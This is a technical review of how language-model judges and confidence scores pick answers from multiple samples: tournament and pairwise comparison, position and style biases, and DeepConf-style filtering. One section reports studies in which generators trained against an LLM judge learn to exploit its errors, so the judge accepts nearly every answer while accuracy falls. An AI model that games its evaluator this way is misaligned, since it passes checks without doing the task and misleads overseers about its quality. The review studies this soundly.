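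In the test with two answers per prompt, where comparison nearly tripled the share of the gain, it also reduced ties from 60% to 4%. Separate scores tied on 3,662 pairs in which one answer was better according to the reference labels. Comparison picked a winner in 98% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, so the judge could evidently detect many differences that its separate scores did not show. Across all the pairs, comparison was 66% accurate when the reference scores were close and 94% accurate when they were far apart.

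Two features of this test may have made comparison look better than it would in a tournament. In 500 of the 7,000 pairs, one answer was normal and the other deliberately bad, and the judge got nearly all of these right. Landesberg also took the scores that came with the dataset as given and used them as the reference labels. If those scores partly reward style, a judge that responds to style would agree with them more often.

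In Landesberg's test with four answers per prompt, comparison did worse than separate scoring. GPT-4.1-mini compared all six pairs for each of 100 prompts and captured 12.3% of the possible gain, against 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 captured 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. Comparison also used more than twice as many tokens with both models. The samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8% is so far above its 21% on the main test that the exact figures are unreliable. But comparison clearly does not always recover the gain that separate scoring misses.

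The four answers in the main test came from two models with different instructions, while best-of-n usually draws all its answers from one generator. In a pilot on 24 prompts, with four samples per prompt from a single generator, choosing by GPT-4.1-mini's separate scores captured only 2.2% of the possible gain. Answers from one generator may be harder to tell apart, and Landesberg did not test side-by-side comparison on them.

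Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Knockout LLM Assessment*, used a tournament to grade answers rather than to choose the best one. In each match, the judge scores both answers, and the one with the higher score advances. An answer's grade is the average of its scores. They tested three Llama models as judges on 1,120 answers to university exam questions and 2,100 machine translations, and compared the grades with those of human experts.

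Averaged over all tests, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.405 for separate grading to 0.475 for the knockout with both orders. On exam answers, the correlation was 0.48 for answers that lost in the first round and 0.56 for those that reached later rounds. On translations, it was 0.23 for first-round losers and 0.15 for answers that reached later rounds. The correlation for the 70-billion-parameter judge, which graded translations best on its own, fell from 0.397 with separate grading to 0.268 with the knockout.

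Sandan and colleagues suggest that seeing other answers helps a judge on complex tasks, but only adds noise on a simple task that the judge can already grade well without them. Some of the rise on exams could also come from averaging, since answers that survive longer have more scores to average, which makes their grades more reliable even if comparison itself adds nothing. Some of the fall on translations could occur because survivors are likely to be closer in quality, which lowers a correlation. The study measured the accuracy of grades, so it doesn't show whether the tournament's winner was the best answer.

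### Substance and style

Comparison makes a judge more sensitive to small differences of any kind. Suppose a judge would rate two answers 7.1 and 7.4 on a ten-point scale. If the scores are rounded to whole numbers, both answers get a 7 and tie. In a side-by-side comparison, the judge can pick the second answer because of the 0.3-point difference. This improves the choice if that answer is ahead because it avoids a small mistake, but it rewards tone if the answer is ahead because it sounds more confident.

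This fits most of the results. When one solution contains a wrong step, the judge can check that difference, and Zhou and colleagues' judge was better at choosing between a correct and an incorrect program when it saw both. When two answers are equally good, the judge can only compare style, as in the formatting test, where both answers followed every rule.

In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt had five judges compare the answers of 10 to 27 models on five benchmarks with known answers, then ranked the models with a Bradley–Terry fit. The ranking agreed closely with the one based on accuracy, with a rank correlation above 0.79 on every benchmark. In about 60% of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, and here the judges relied on superficial cues such as "echo", or repetitive text. The probability that the judge preferred a given answer was 0.81 or 0.29, depending on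 echo. On pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the effect of echo disappeared.

Remeli and Hardt ranked whole models, which averages over many questions, but their result on pairs also applies to tournaments. A stylistic preference between two correct answers does no harm, since either is a good choice. A preference between two wrong answers can do harm in later rounds. Suppose 10% of the wrong answers to a question have a confident tone, and the judge always prefers that tone when both answers are wrong. Among wrong answers that have met only other wrong answers, the confident share is 19% after one round, 34% after two and 57% after three. This increase is harmless if tone no longer influences the judge once a correct answer is in the match, as was the case with echo. Otherwise, the correct answer has to beat stronger opponents in each round.

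In LLMBar's misleading pairs, a person can see that one answer departs from the instruction, but the weaker judges still chose it when it was more polished. Side-by-side comparison therefore helps when the judge can find the substantive difference and gives it more weight than style.

Open-ended questions are harder still, because people disagree about which answer is better. Lushtaku and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with human votes on English prompts from a public site. With their tuned prompt, the models had a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers judged 200 pairs themselves, their kappa was only about 0.2. When people agree so little, it is hard to tell whether a judge's preference for a certain style is legitimate or a bias.

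### What the corrections leave in place

The usual correction for position bias is to ask for a verdict in both orders, but this removes less error than it may seem to. For example, a judge might pick the better answer 90% of the time when that answer is in the favoured position and 60% of the time otherwise. One comparison in random order is then right 75% of the time. If the judge compares the pair in both orders, both verdicts are right 54% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time, and they disagree 42% of the time. If a coin flip settles the disagreements, the result is again right 75% of the time.

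The second verdict is still useful in other ways. The two verdicts agree on 58% of pairs and are right on 93% of those, so a tournament can run extra comparisons on the rest or give them to a stronger judge. Guan and Du replaced each order-dependent vote with a random one, which stops position from pushing all five votes in a match towards the same answer. Scores also carry more information than verdicts, because a clear lead in one order can outweigh a narrow one in the other. Sandan and colleagues averaged the scores from both orders, which improved the correlation with experts in seven of nine cases.

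A statistical model can also correct for order. As *DIAL* (2026) notes, researchers can add an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model. If candidate i comes first, its chance of beating j becomes

1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j + b))),

where b measures the judge's preference for the first position. The fit needs enough matches to separate b from the strengths, and a single b misses a bias that grows when the answers are close. Developers can instead train a judge to give the same verdict in both orders. That doesn't make the verdict correct.

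None of these methods removes a judge's preference for something in the answer itself, because changing the order doesn't change the text. Tripathi and colleagues had the judge compare the answers in both orders, and rewriting an answer still changed about a third of the preferences.

One such preference is for longer answers. AlpacaEval, the open-ended test that Xu and colleagues used, has a length-controlled version that adjusts a judge's verdicts for the difference in length between the answers. This can work well for ranking models over hundreds of prompts, but it is riskier for choosing one answer, since a solution may be longer because it includes a step that the others lack. Landesberg tried a related correction on five judges' separate scores by adding answer length to a calibration model. The share of the possible gain rose by 2.6 points on average because length broke many ties,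 but among pairs that did not tie, the scores agreed with the reference on the better answer 3.7 points less often.

Length control also doesn't correct for tone, and doing so would require a way to measure it. PREPAIR and Guan and Du's separate criteria don't require a list of biases, because they focus the judge on the substance of each answer. They can still fail if the judge can't find the mistake. Jeong and colleagues' best judge, GPT-4o, chose the wrong answer in about 14% of the misleading pairs even with PREPAIR.

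## Does judge exploitation grow with the number of samples?

The clearest evidence of growing exploitation would be the pattern Gao and colleagues found with reward models. As the pool gets larger, the judge's approval of the selected answers would keep rising, while their accuracy by an independent standard would rise and then fall. That standard is an answer key for exam questions and a set of tests for programs. For open-ended questions it has to be human raters or another model, and another model may share the judge's biases.

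In a knockout the judge gives no score, so researchers have to measure its approval separately, for example by matching each winner against fresh answers from the same generator and recording how often the judge prefers the winner. If that win rate rises with N while accuracy falls, the tournament is selecting for the judge's mistakes.

Wahi points out that exploitation can also raise approval while quality stays flat. But flat accuracy is harder to interpret, because accuracy also levels off when further sampling yields few more correct answers or when the judge lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

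The pattern may not appear in small pools. If one in 1,000 answers to a question fools the judge, a pool of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing such an answer, so these answers can lower accuracy on that question by at most about 6 points.

### Selection from growing pools

Chen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues tested knockouts with up to 64 candidates, and Zhou and colleagues ran a full round-robin with 40. Both knockouts were more accurate with their largest pools than with their smallest, although the gains had begun to level off. This is reassuring for pools of that size. But on some problems, the best reward models that Yano and colleagues tested kept their accuracy up to a few hundred samples before it collapsed, so tests that stop at 64 candidates could miss a similar decline in tournaments.

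*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested using a judge to choose among 4, 8, 20 or 40 answers to open-ended questions in medicine and science. The judge scored each answer separately rather than comparing answers in a tournament, and the system returned the one with the highest score. The judge worked from a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question, and an answer's score was the weighted share of the criteria it met. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the selected answers.

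The selected answers beat a single answer in all 32 combinations that Zhang and colleagues tested, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with 4 answers to 17.2 with 40. The average quality of the whole pool hardly changed, so the gain came from selection.

If the judge's scores and the grader's were normally distributed and equally well correlated at every quality level, the gain would be proportional to the expected maximum of N normal draws. That maximum is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean for 4 draws and 2.16 for 40, so the gain would grow by a factor of 2.1 from 4 samples to 40. It grew by a factor of 2.2, so we see no sign that the judges become less reliable among the highest-scoring answers.

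The main reservation is that the grader was a language model. If it shares a preference with the judge, such as a preference for answers that sound thorough, its grades will rise with the judge's scores and can hide a fall in real quality. One of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, comes from the same family as the grader. That alone probably did not inflate the results much. When Zhang and colleagues used the same two judges to guide other kinds of search, the judge from a different family, Qwen3-30B, produced the larger gain in every matched comparison. But both judges could share a bias with the grader, since Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies often make the same errors.

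A judge with a rubric of specific criteria is also probably less swayed by style than one that must decide which answer is better overall, but most questions people ask a model come without a rubric.

One of those other kinds of search, beam search, did make answers worse. The generator writes several continuations of a partial answer, and the judge decides which to keep. On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1 without search. With GPT-OSS-20B choosing among its partial answers, it scored 40.5 with 4 continuations per step, 45.4 with 8 and 51.0 with 20. More search reduced the harm, but the judge kept a quarter of the continuations at every size, so these results do not show what happens when it selects more strictly.

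### One correct answer among several flawed ones

*Time to REFLECT* found judges less accurate with several flawed alternatives than with one, but it is a less direct test of growing pools. The study copied verified runs of AI research agents and had a language model plant one specific flaw in each copy. A judge succeeded only if it scored the verified run above every flawed copy, so a tie counted as a failure.

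We would expect some drop even without exploitation, because every added alternative was flawed, whereas a generator that writes more answers adds correct ones as well as wrong ones.

The flaws also differ from those that selection would exploit. The researchers kept each edit small and fluent so that a judge could not pick the original by noticing a change in length or format. When a judge chose a flawed copy, it had usually missed the flaw or misjudged its importance, since nothing had been added to the copy to make the judge prefer it.

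These judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, missed many flaws. Even against a single flawed copy, the best judge scored the verified run higher in only 45.7% of pairs with a reasoning flaw and 54.5% of pairs with a flaw in tool use. Scoring individual steps instead of the whole run improved accuracy. For GPT-5.4 with a rubric, accuracy on reasoning flaws rose from 37.1% to 55.7%. The loss from adding alternatives was greatest when judges read the agents' long records of steps, and smaller when they read final reports.

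### Judges that read many candidates at once

A judge can also compare more than two answers in one call. In *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model reads up to 16 solutions to a mathematics problem and picks the best. Larger pools are split into groups, and the winner of each group advances to the next round. With 64 candidates, a knockout between pairs takes 63 comparisons in six rounds, while one with groups of 16 takes five in two rounds.

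Group size made almost no difference to accuracy. The researchers had QwQ-32B write 64 solutions to each of 256 competition problems and then select among them. Accuracy was 72.1% with groups of 2, 72.6% with 4, 72.3% with 8 and 72.1% with 16, a range of about one problem. Running the selection eight times and taking a vote raised accuracy to between 73.0% and 73.4%. If the judge's errors had been independent from call to call, such different brackets would probably have given different results, so the similar figures suggest that its preference on each problem was mostly fixed.

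The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of candidates when each model selected among its own solutions. For 4 to 16 candidates, the model made as many selections as there were candidates. For 64 candidates, it ran a knockout with groups of 8, repeated 32 times.

| Candidates | QwQ-32B | DeepSeek-R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 69.5% | 82.4% |
| 8 | 69.5% | 85.9% |
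| 16 | 71.9% | 87.1% |
| 64 | 73.0% | 87.1% |

Accuracy did not fall as candidates were added, but most of the gain came within the first 16. At least one of QwQ's 64 solutions was correct on 85.2% of the problems, so its selection still failed on about 12% of them. Toshniwal and colleagues don't report this figure for smaller pools, so we can't tell whether selection failures became more common as the pool grew.

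Two features of the method may protect it from exploitation. The judge reads summaries written by another model, so persuasive wording in the original solutions may not survive. The judge is also prompted to group solutions by final answer, so it can see when one disagrees with most of the others. A rare wrong answer then has to overcome the majority, much as it would in a weighted vote. Grouping isn't possible for essays, which have no final answers, and a judge that reads only two solutions learns little about the others.

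A small model can learn this kind of selection. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter model whenever it picked a correct solution from a set of 2 to 16. Symbolic checkers or unit tests determined which solutions were correct. On AIME 2024, with eight candidates from a generator of the same size, a random candidate was correct 45.4% of the time. The untrained selector reached 48.8%, the trained one 65.0% and majority voting 63.3%, and the maximum possible was 70.0%. The gains were much smaller on programming problems. Training on mathematics also helped the model select among solutions from larger generators, whose mistakes it had not seen in training.

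Training a judge on verified answers should weaken its preference for wrong answers that a generator often writes. It may have less effect on rare wrong answers, which seldom appear in the training sets. Every test used eight candidates, so the results can't show whether exploitation grows with N.

### Training a generator against a judge

Training optimizes for a judge's approval far more strongly than selection does. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers to a question, the judge scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated generator then writes the next answers, so small gains in approval accumulate.

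Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained generators with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the GSM8K arithmetic problems. The judge saw the problem and one solution, but not the reference answer. The reward depended on how strongly the judge leaned towards "yes" when asked whether the final answer was correct. The table shows the smaller generator after 150 training steps. Accuracy is the share of 200 problems outside the training set that it answered correctly without random sampling, and acceptance is the share of all 200 answers that the judge approved.

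| Judge | Acceptance, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The judges approved more answers in every case, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Flat accuracy alone would not show that the judge was at fault, because rewarding this generator for correct answers did not clearly raise its accuracy either. For the larger generator, correct-answer rewards raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but no judge produced an average gain above 3.7 points.

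Most of the wrong answers the judges accepted were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one, the generator correctly found that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted it.

Wang also found that the best predictor of how far exploitation goes was how well the judge separated correct from wrong answers before training, measured by the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Judges that separated them better ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. Larger judges did better within each family, but size was a poor guide across families, as the three largest judges in the table show.

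It is less clear what determines how fast a generator exploits a judge. Two planned comparisons went against the common view that exploitation is faster when the judge has a smaller lead in ability. The 0.5-billion generator faced a 3-billion judge, a wider gap than between the 1.5-billion generator and the 7-billion judge, yet it reached the chosen level of exploitation 3.5 times sooner. With only 12 combinations of judge and generator, Wang could not show that the judge's accuracy explained the speed better than the gap did.

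Training against a judge can also work. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a frozen copy of itself as judge. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, the generator learned to exploit three of four judge prompts. With the fourth, which spelled out the checks most explicitly, it improved by roughly 20%, about as much as when an exact program checked the answers. On simple integration problems, the judge wrongly accepted or rejected about 10% of answers, and the generator still kept improving. A judge's error rate therefore matters less than whether the generator can find errors to exploit repeatedly.

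#### Which loophole a generator finds

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied a cruder kind of wrong answer, which contains no solution but which some judges accept as matching the reference. They defined 14 such patterns and, before training, measured how often the generator wrote each one and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per training step gives the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of accepted examples per step.

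Exposure predicted which pattern the generator would exploit first in all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred. The judge's acceptance rate predicted it correctly in 6 runs, and the rate at which the generator produced each pattern did so in 2. In 5 of the 12 runs, the pattern exploited first had neither the highest acceptance rate nor the highest frequency. Before exploitation began, the generator had typically collected several hundred accepted examples of the pattern.

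These results depended on Lyu and colleagues first teaching the generator to write the patterns more often, since only 19 of its 174,760 answers contained them before training. Control runs without this step showed no exploitation in 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where the generator was initially right about 17% of the time. An accepted answer stands out more on these problems, so the training method rewards it more strongly.

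### What carries over to selection

Wahi compares three ways of optimizing against a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its samples, and revising a prompt that accompanies every question. The table draws on that comparison.

| | Changing weights | Selecting among samples | Revising a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers it can return | Answers that were almost never sampled before can become common | Only answers that appear among the N samples | Whatever the model writes under the new prompt |
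| Effect on later questions | Persists in the model | None, unless someone tunes the selection rule | Persists in the prompt |
| Limit on the change in behaviour | Penalties or less training | At most log N in KL divergence | Length limits, which do not cap the change |
| What people can inspect | Parameters, which are hard to interpret | The pool and the choice made | The text, though its effects are hard to foresee |

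The distance a generator has moved from its original behaviour gives a rough way to compare training with selection, though it does not by itself determine the harm, because a judge's errors may lie close to the answers that the generator usually writes. Wang measured this distance at the point where the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted had risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. For the small generator and the 3-billion judge, the KL divergence was 5.0 to 7.3. By the formula for best-of-n, selection would need about 400 to 4,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence. For the larger generator and the 7-billion judge, the divergence was 13.5 to 15.8, which corresponds to about 2 million to 20 million samples.

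Selection could fool a judge at a smaller divergence than these figures imply. Training also changed the generators in ways that probably had little to do with the judge's mistakes, such as making their random samples more like their single best guess. Still, the figures suggest that selecting from pools of 64 puts much less pressure on a judge than training does.

The formula for exposure also applies to selection. In a pool of N answers, the expected number of accepted examples of a pattern is N times how often the generator writes it times how often the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues found that about one answer in 9,200 naturally matched any of their patterns. At that rate, a pool of 64 would have a less than 1% chance of containing a match, and a pool of about 6,400 would have an even chance. Training can make such a pattern common after a few hundred accepted examples, but selection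 doesn't change how often the generator writes it. Inputs that people write specifically to fool a judge matter for selection only if they get into the generator's answers.

Fluent wrong solutions are a more immediate risk, because the generator writes them from the start. Before training, Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 26.5% of the small generator's wrong answers at a threshold where it accepted 80% of the correct ones. About 24% of the sampled answers were correct. On a question with these rates, a random pick from the accepted answers in a large pool is correct about 49% of the time, twice as often as a single sample, and this figure does not fall as the pool grows. The judge is therefore useful for selection, even though training against it lowered accuracy.

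Unlike an accept-or-reject verdict, a detailed score or a tournament can also rank an accepted wrong answer above the correct ones, so accuracy can fall as N grows. In a very large pool, how highly the judge ranks such an answer matters more than how often the generator writes it. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in training. In six runs, a second pattern took hold after the first, and in all six the judge accepted the second pattern more often.

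OpenDeepThink and Co-Scientist fall between selection and training because they leave the generator's weights unchanged but write new candidates from those the judge preferred. Such a system can produce answers that the generator would almost never have written by itself, so the number of candidates understates how strongly the system optimizes against the judge.

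## Does confidence still indicate correctness among the most confident samples?

Confidence scores can distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question somewhat better than chance. The best of the four scores that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in 62% of pairs. But this figure is an average over all pairs, and selection from a large pool uses only the highest-scoring answers.

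Suppose that a generator's answers to one question, sorted by confidence, are correct at these rates.

| Confidence | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| Lowest 50% | 30% |
| Next 40% | 60% |
| Next 9% | 75% |
| Top 1% | 20% |

If confidence carries no information within each group, a correct answer outranks a wrong one about 67% of the time. The most confident answer is correct 46% of the time with one sample, 64% with 8, 49% with 64 and 24% with 256. If the top 1% were right 90% of the time instead of 20%, a correct answer would outrank a wrong one 68% of the time, but the most confident of 256 samples would be correct 89% of the time. How often correct answers outrank wrong ones on average is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of selection from a large pool.

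### When the most probable output is a bad one

In 2019, Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne used exact search to find a machine translation model's most probable output for each sentence in a test set. For more than half of the sentences, that output was empty.

Every extra token lowers the probability of a text. If each token in a good 30-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 44,000. If the model wrongly stops before the first word once in 10,000 attempts, the empty string is more than four times as probable as that translation. Good translations are far more likely as a group, but their probability is spread over a great many wordings.

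Ordinary search methods usually missed the empty string because they examined few candidates. A small pool of samples would usually miss it too. In this example, a pool of 64 has a 0.6% chance of containing it, but a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance. If the pool contained the empty string, a rule that returned the most probable text would pick it.

Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes the advantage of short texts, but it can favour repetitive ones, as Kang and colleagues found in responses that never reached an answer. Some newer scores, including PiCSAR, still add up log-probabilities. Bryan Eikema and Wilker Aziz argued in 2020 against looking for the single most probable translation. They found that a translation model's samples represent its knowledge better as a group, and recommended choosing the translation most similar to the others. Majority voting applies the same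 idea to answers that match exactly.

### DeepConf

Fu and colleagues posted DeepConf in August 2025 and published it at ICLR 2026. DeepConf ranks the sampled solutions by confidence, keeps the top 10% or the top 90%, and takes a confidence-weighted vote among them rather than returning the single most confident answer.

They tested five open reasoning models: DeepSeek-8B (a small Qwen3 model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1), Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. The main tests used problems from four mathematics competitions, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BRUMO 2025 and HMMT 2025. For each problem, they generated 4,096 complete solutions, then drew up to 512 of them at random and applied each selection rule. They repeated every draw 64 times and averaged the results.

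For each of the 20 combinations of model and competition, they compared the best accuracy each method reached with up to 512 samples. Keeping the 10% of samples with the highest lowest-group confidence beat majority voting in 12 combinations, by up to 9.4 points, and did worse in 8, by up to 4.7 points, for an average gain of 1.2 points. Keeping 90% was safer but had little effect, ranging from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 0.7, with an average gain of 0.2.

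The gains differed a lot between models. The table shows accuracy with 512 samples, averaged over the four competitions.

| Model | Majority voting | Top 90% by lowest-group confidence | Top 10% by lowest-group confidence | Top 10% by average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 83.0% | 82.7% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9% | 76.1% | 77.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.5% | 80.8% | 81.9% | 82.7% |
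| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.3% | 92.4% | 92.1% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.2% |

Most of the average gain came from DeepSeek-8B. The two GPT-OSS models, which were the most accurate, gained nothing from keeping only the most confident 10% of samples. Majority voting already solved most of the problems for them, so a stricter filter could overturn more correct answers than it could fix wrong ones.

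The best-known result, 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, came from keeping the 10% of solutions with the highest confidence over their last 2,048 tokens. Majority voting reached 97.0%, a difference of about one problem out of 30. On HMMT 2025, the same rule lowered the model's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Repeating the draws 64 times removes most of the luck in sampling, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

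Weighting the votes by confidence had almost no effect by itself. When Fu and colleagues weighted all 512 votes and dropped none, average accuracy was 83.0%, the same as for unweighted voting. The gains and losses both came from filtering the votes.

#### Confidently wrong solutions

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to rare problems where confidence concentrates on a wrong answer. In the worst case, GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT 2025, keeping the top 10% of samples by average confidence lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 80.3%, a loss of nearly four problems out of 30. Keeping the top 10% by lowest-group confidence lowered accuracy by less than a point, so different scores can fail on different problems.

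They also varied the share of solutions they kept. The table shows three of the patterns, again with the best accuracy each rule reached with up to 512 samples.

| Model and test | All | Top 90% | Top 75% | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 75.4% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 64.0% | 64.5% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 64.4% |
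| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.6% | 82.7% | 81.8% | 79.5% | 79.4% | 77.9% |

For DeepSeek-8B, confidence was still useful when only the most confident tenth of samples were kept. For Qwen3-32B, stricter filtering raised accuracy until only the top quarter remained, and filtering further lowered it. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, almost any filtering lowered accuracy. Someone choosing a cutoff for a new test would not know in advance which pattern to expect.

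#### Why a vote limits the damage

In the example at the start of this section, the most confident 1% of answers are mostly wrong, but about 70% of the top tenth are correct. With a large pool, a vote among the top tenth is therefore almost always right, while the single most confident answer is usually wrong.

If all the other votes go to the correct answer, a wrong answer needs more than half of the votes to win. A confident wrong answer must therefore make up more than 5% of all samples if the most confident 10% vote, and more than 45% if the most confident 90% vote. If the rule returns the single most confident answer, one sample is enough. A confident wrong answer that the generator writes once in 500 attempts will appear in about 64% of pools of 512 samples.

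A filter that keeps a fixed share of samples also gets no stricter as the pool grows. Keeping the top tenth shifts the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log 10, or 2.3, which is about the same as best-of-26. Returning the single most confident of 512 samples would give a divergence of about 5.2. DeepConf's budgets of 512 samples therefore made the vote steadier but tested confidence only for selecting the top tenth, so they do not show whether the top 1% or the single most confident solution can be trusted.

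#### Savings from stopping early

With a budget of 512 solutions and the 10% setting, the version of DeepConf that stops low-confidence solutions early used 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the competitions than a majority vote over all 512. Some of the saving comes from a second rule, which ends sampling once one answer holds 95% of the vote. Majority voting could also use this rule. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, stopping low-confidence solutions saved 30% of the tokens, and adding the second rule raised the saving to 67%.

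### Confidence and the length of a solution

Confidence scores may identify correct solutions partly because they are higher for short ones. Reasoning models often write more when they struggle, so shorter solutions to the same problem tend to be correct more often.

*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) examined DeepConf's main score. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 16 solutions to each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K. The table shows how often a correct solution ranked above a wrong one to the same problem, where guessing gives 50%.

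| Ranking | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-group confidence | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Shortest solution first | 71.5% | 63.6% |
| Lowest-group confidence, after removing the effect of length | 48.6% | 52.0% |

Ranking by length did better than ranking by confidence on MATH-500 and about as well on GSM8K. After Mallappa removed the part of the confidence score that length explained, the remainder did no better than guessing.

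The link with length comes from taking a minimum over windows, because longer solutions have more windows and the lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few. The lowest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 0.6 for the lowest of two. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would almost remove this effect if confidence varied independently between tokens, but confidence drifts slowly over long stretches.

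Mallappa confirmed this within single solutions, which rules out differences between solutions as the cause. The lowest-group confidence of a MATH-500 solution was 0.74 lower on average when measured over the first 6,144 tokens than over the first 2,048. It was only 0.15 lower when Mallappa shuffled the tokens of the same solutions, which keeps the values but removes the drift.

Average confidence was less strongly correlated with length than confidence measures that take a minimum. Among correct MATH-500 solutions, the rank correlation between average confidence and length was -0.08, which agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that self-certainty hardly depends on length. On GSM8K, however, it was -0.50.

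Filtering by any of the scores made little difference to the final vote. Voting among the top 6% to 75% of solutions gave an accuracy of 89.0% to 92.0% on MATH-500, compared with 92.0% for a vote among all of them. On GSM8K it gave 87.7% to 93.3%, compared with 91.0%.

The audit covers one small model on fairly easy tests. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems and 96 of the GSM8K problems had both correct and wrong solutions to rank. Many solutions were also shorter than one 2,048-token window, so their lowest-group score is the same as their average. Mallappa cautions that the results do not show that confidence filtering fails for larger models on harder problems.

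Taking a minimum also can't explain everything Fu and colleagues found, because a score that doesn't use one did about as well. Across 23 combinations of model and test, keeping the top tenth of solutions by confidence over the last 2,048 tokens gave an average accuracy of 84.5%, and keeping the top tenth by lowest-group confidence gave 84.4%. Fu and colleagues did not test a filter that kept only the shortest solutions, so we can't tell how much of their gain that would have achieved.

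If confidence mainly reflects length, relying on it should do more harm among the most confident samples. Shorter solutions may be better on average because they contain fewer false starts, but the shortest of several hundred may include some that skipped a necessary step, with the empty translation as the extreme case.

### How wrong answers come to have high confidence

Token probabilities measure how sure the model is of the next token, which is different from how sure it should be of the final answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, plotted the entropy of the next-token distribution during solutions to AIME 2024 problems by two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base. Entropy fell at a similar rate in correct and wrong solutions, so the models became more certain of each next token whether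 or not they were heading towards the right answer. This is only an illustration from two models on one test, and a similar average decline does not rule out some difference between individual solutions.

Kim and colleagues also used GPT-5 to classify 9,644 wrong solutions by five Qwen models. It classified 58% as breakdowns in reasoning, such as repeating text, drifting to another problem or inventing a theorem. Often no step contained an obvious contradiction, so nothing prompted the model to return to earlier steps.

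A wrong solution in which the model never expresses doubt can have higher confidence than a correct one in which it stops to check and fixes a mistake. Mallappa found that confidence drops by about 1.3 standard deviations on MATH-500 when a model writes a word such as "Wait", then recovers over about 50 tokens. Wrong solutions contained slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens, compared with 5.8 in correct ones), so the drop is a weak sign of an error on average. But the same words also help models find their mistakes. When Kim and colleagues cut off wrong solutions partway, inserted a short expression of doubt and let the model continue, about 15% of the solutions reached the correct answer. When they blocked nine such words in two reasoning models, performance fell by around 10%.

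#### Popular wrong answers

A model can also be confident in a wrong answer because that answer is familiar. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They kept each question and its correct answer fixed and varied how well known the wrong options were, measured by Wikipedia page views. In one example, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici.

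The models' accuracy was 45% when they chose an obscure option and 3% when they chose a famous one, but their confidence did not fall with their accuracy. It averaged between 0.54 and 0.59 whether the option they chose was obscure, moderately known or famous. Much of the fall in accuracy comes from the design of the test, because the correct answers were mostly obscure and several versions deliberately surrounded them with famous wrong ones.

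Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain the errors. Abdallah and colleagues looked at questions that five of the models had answered correctly without any options. When the same models had to choose among options, and every wrong option was more famous than the correct one, they were right only 52% of the time. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models were more accurate, but their preference for famous options did not shrink. The five stronger models that they tested separately, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, showed a weaker preference.

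Voting may not correct this kind of error, because familiarity probably makes the model give the wrong answer often as well as confidently. The study measured the probability of a single option letter, though, so it doesn't show how scores averaged over long reasoning would behave.

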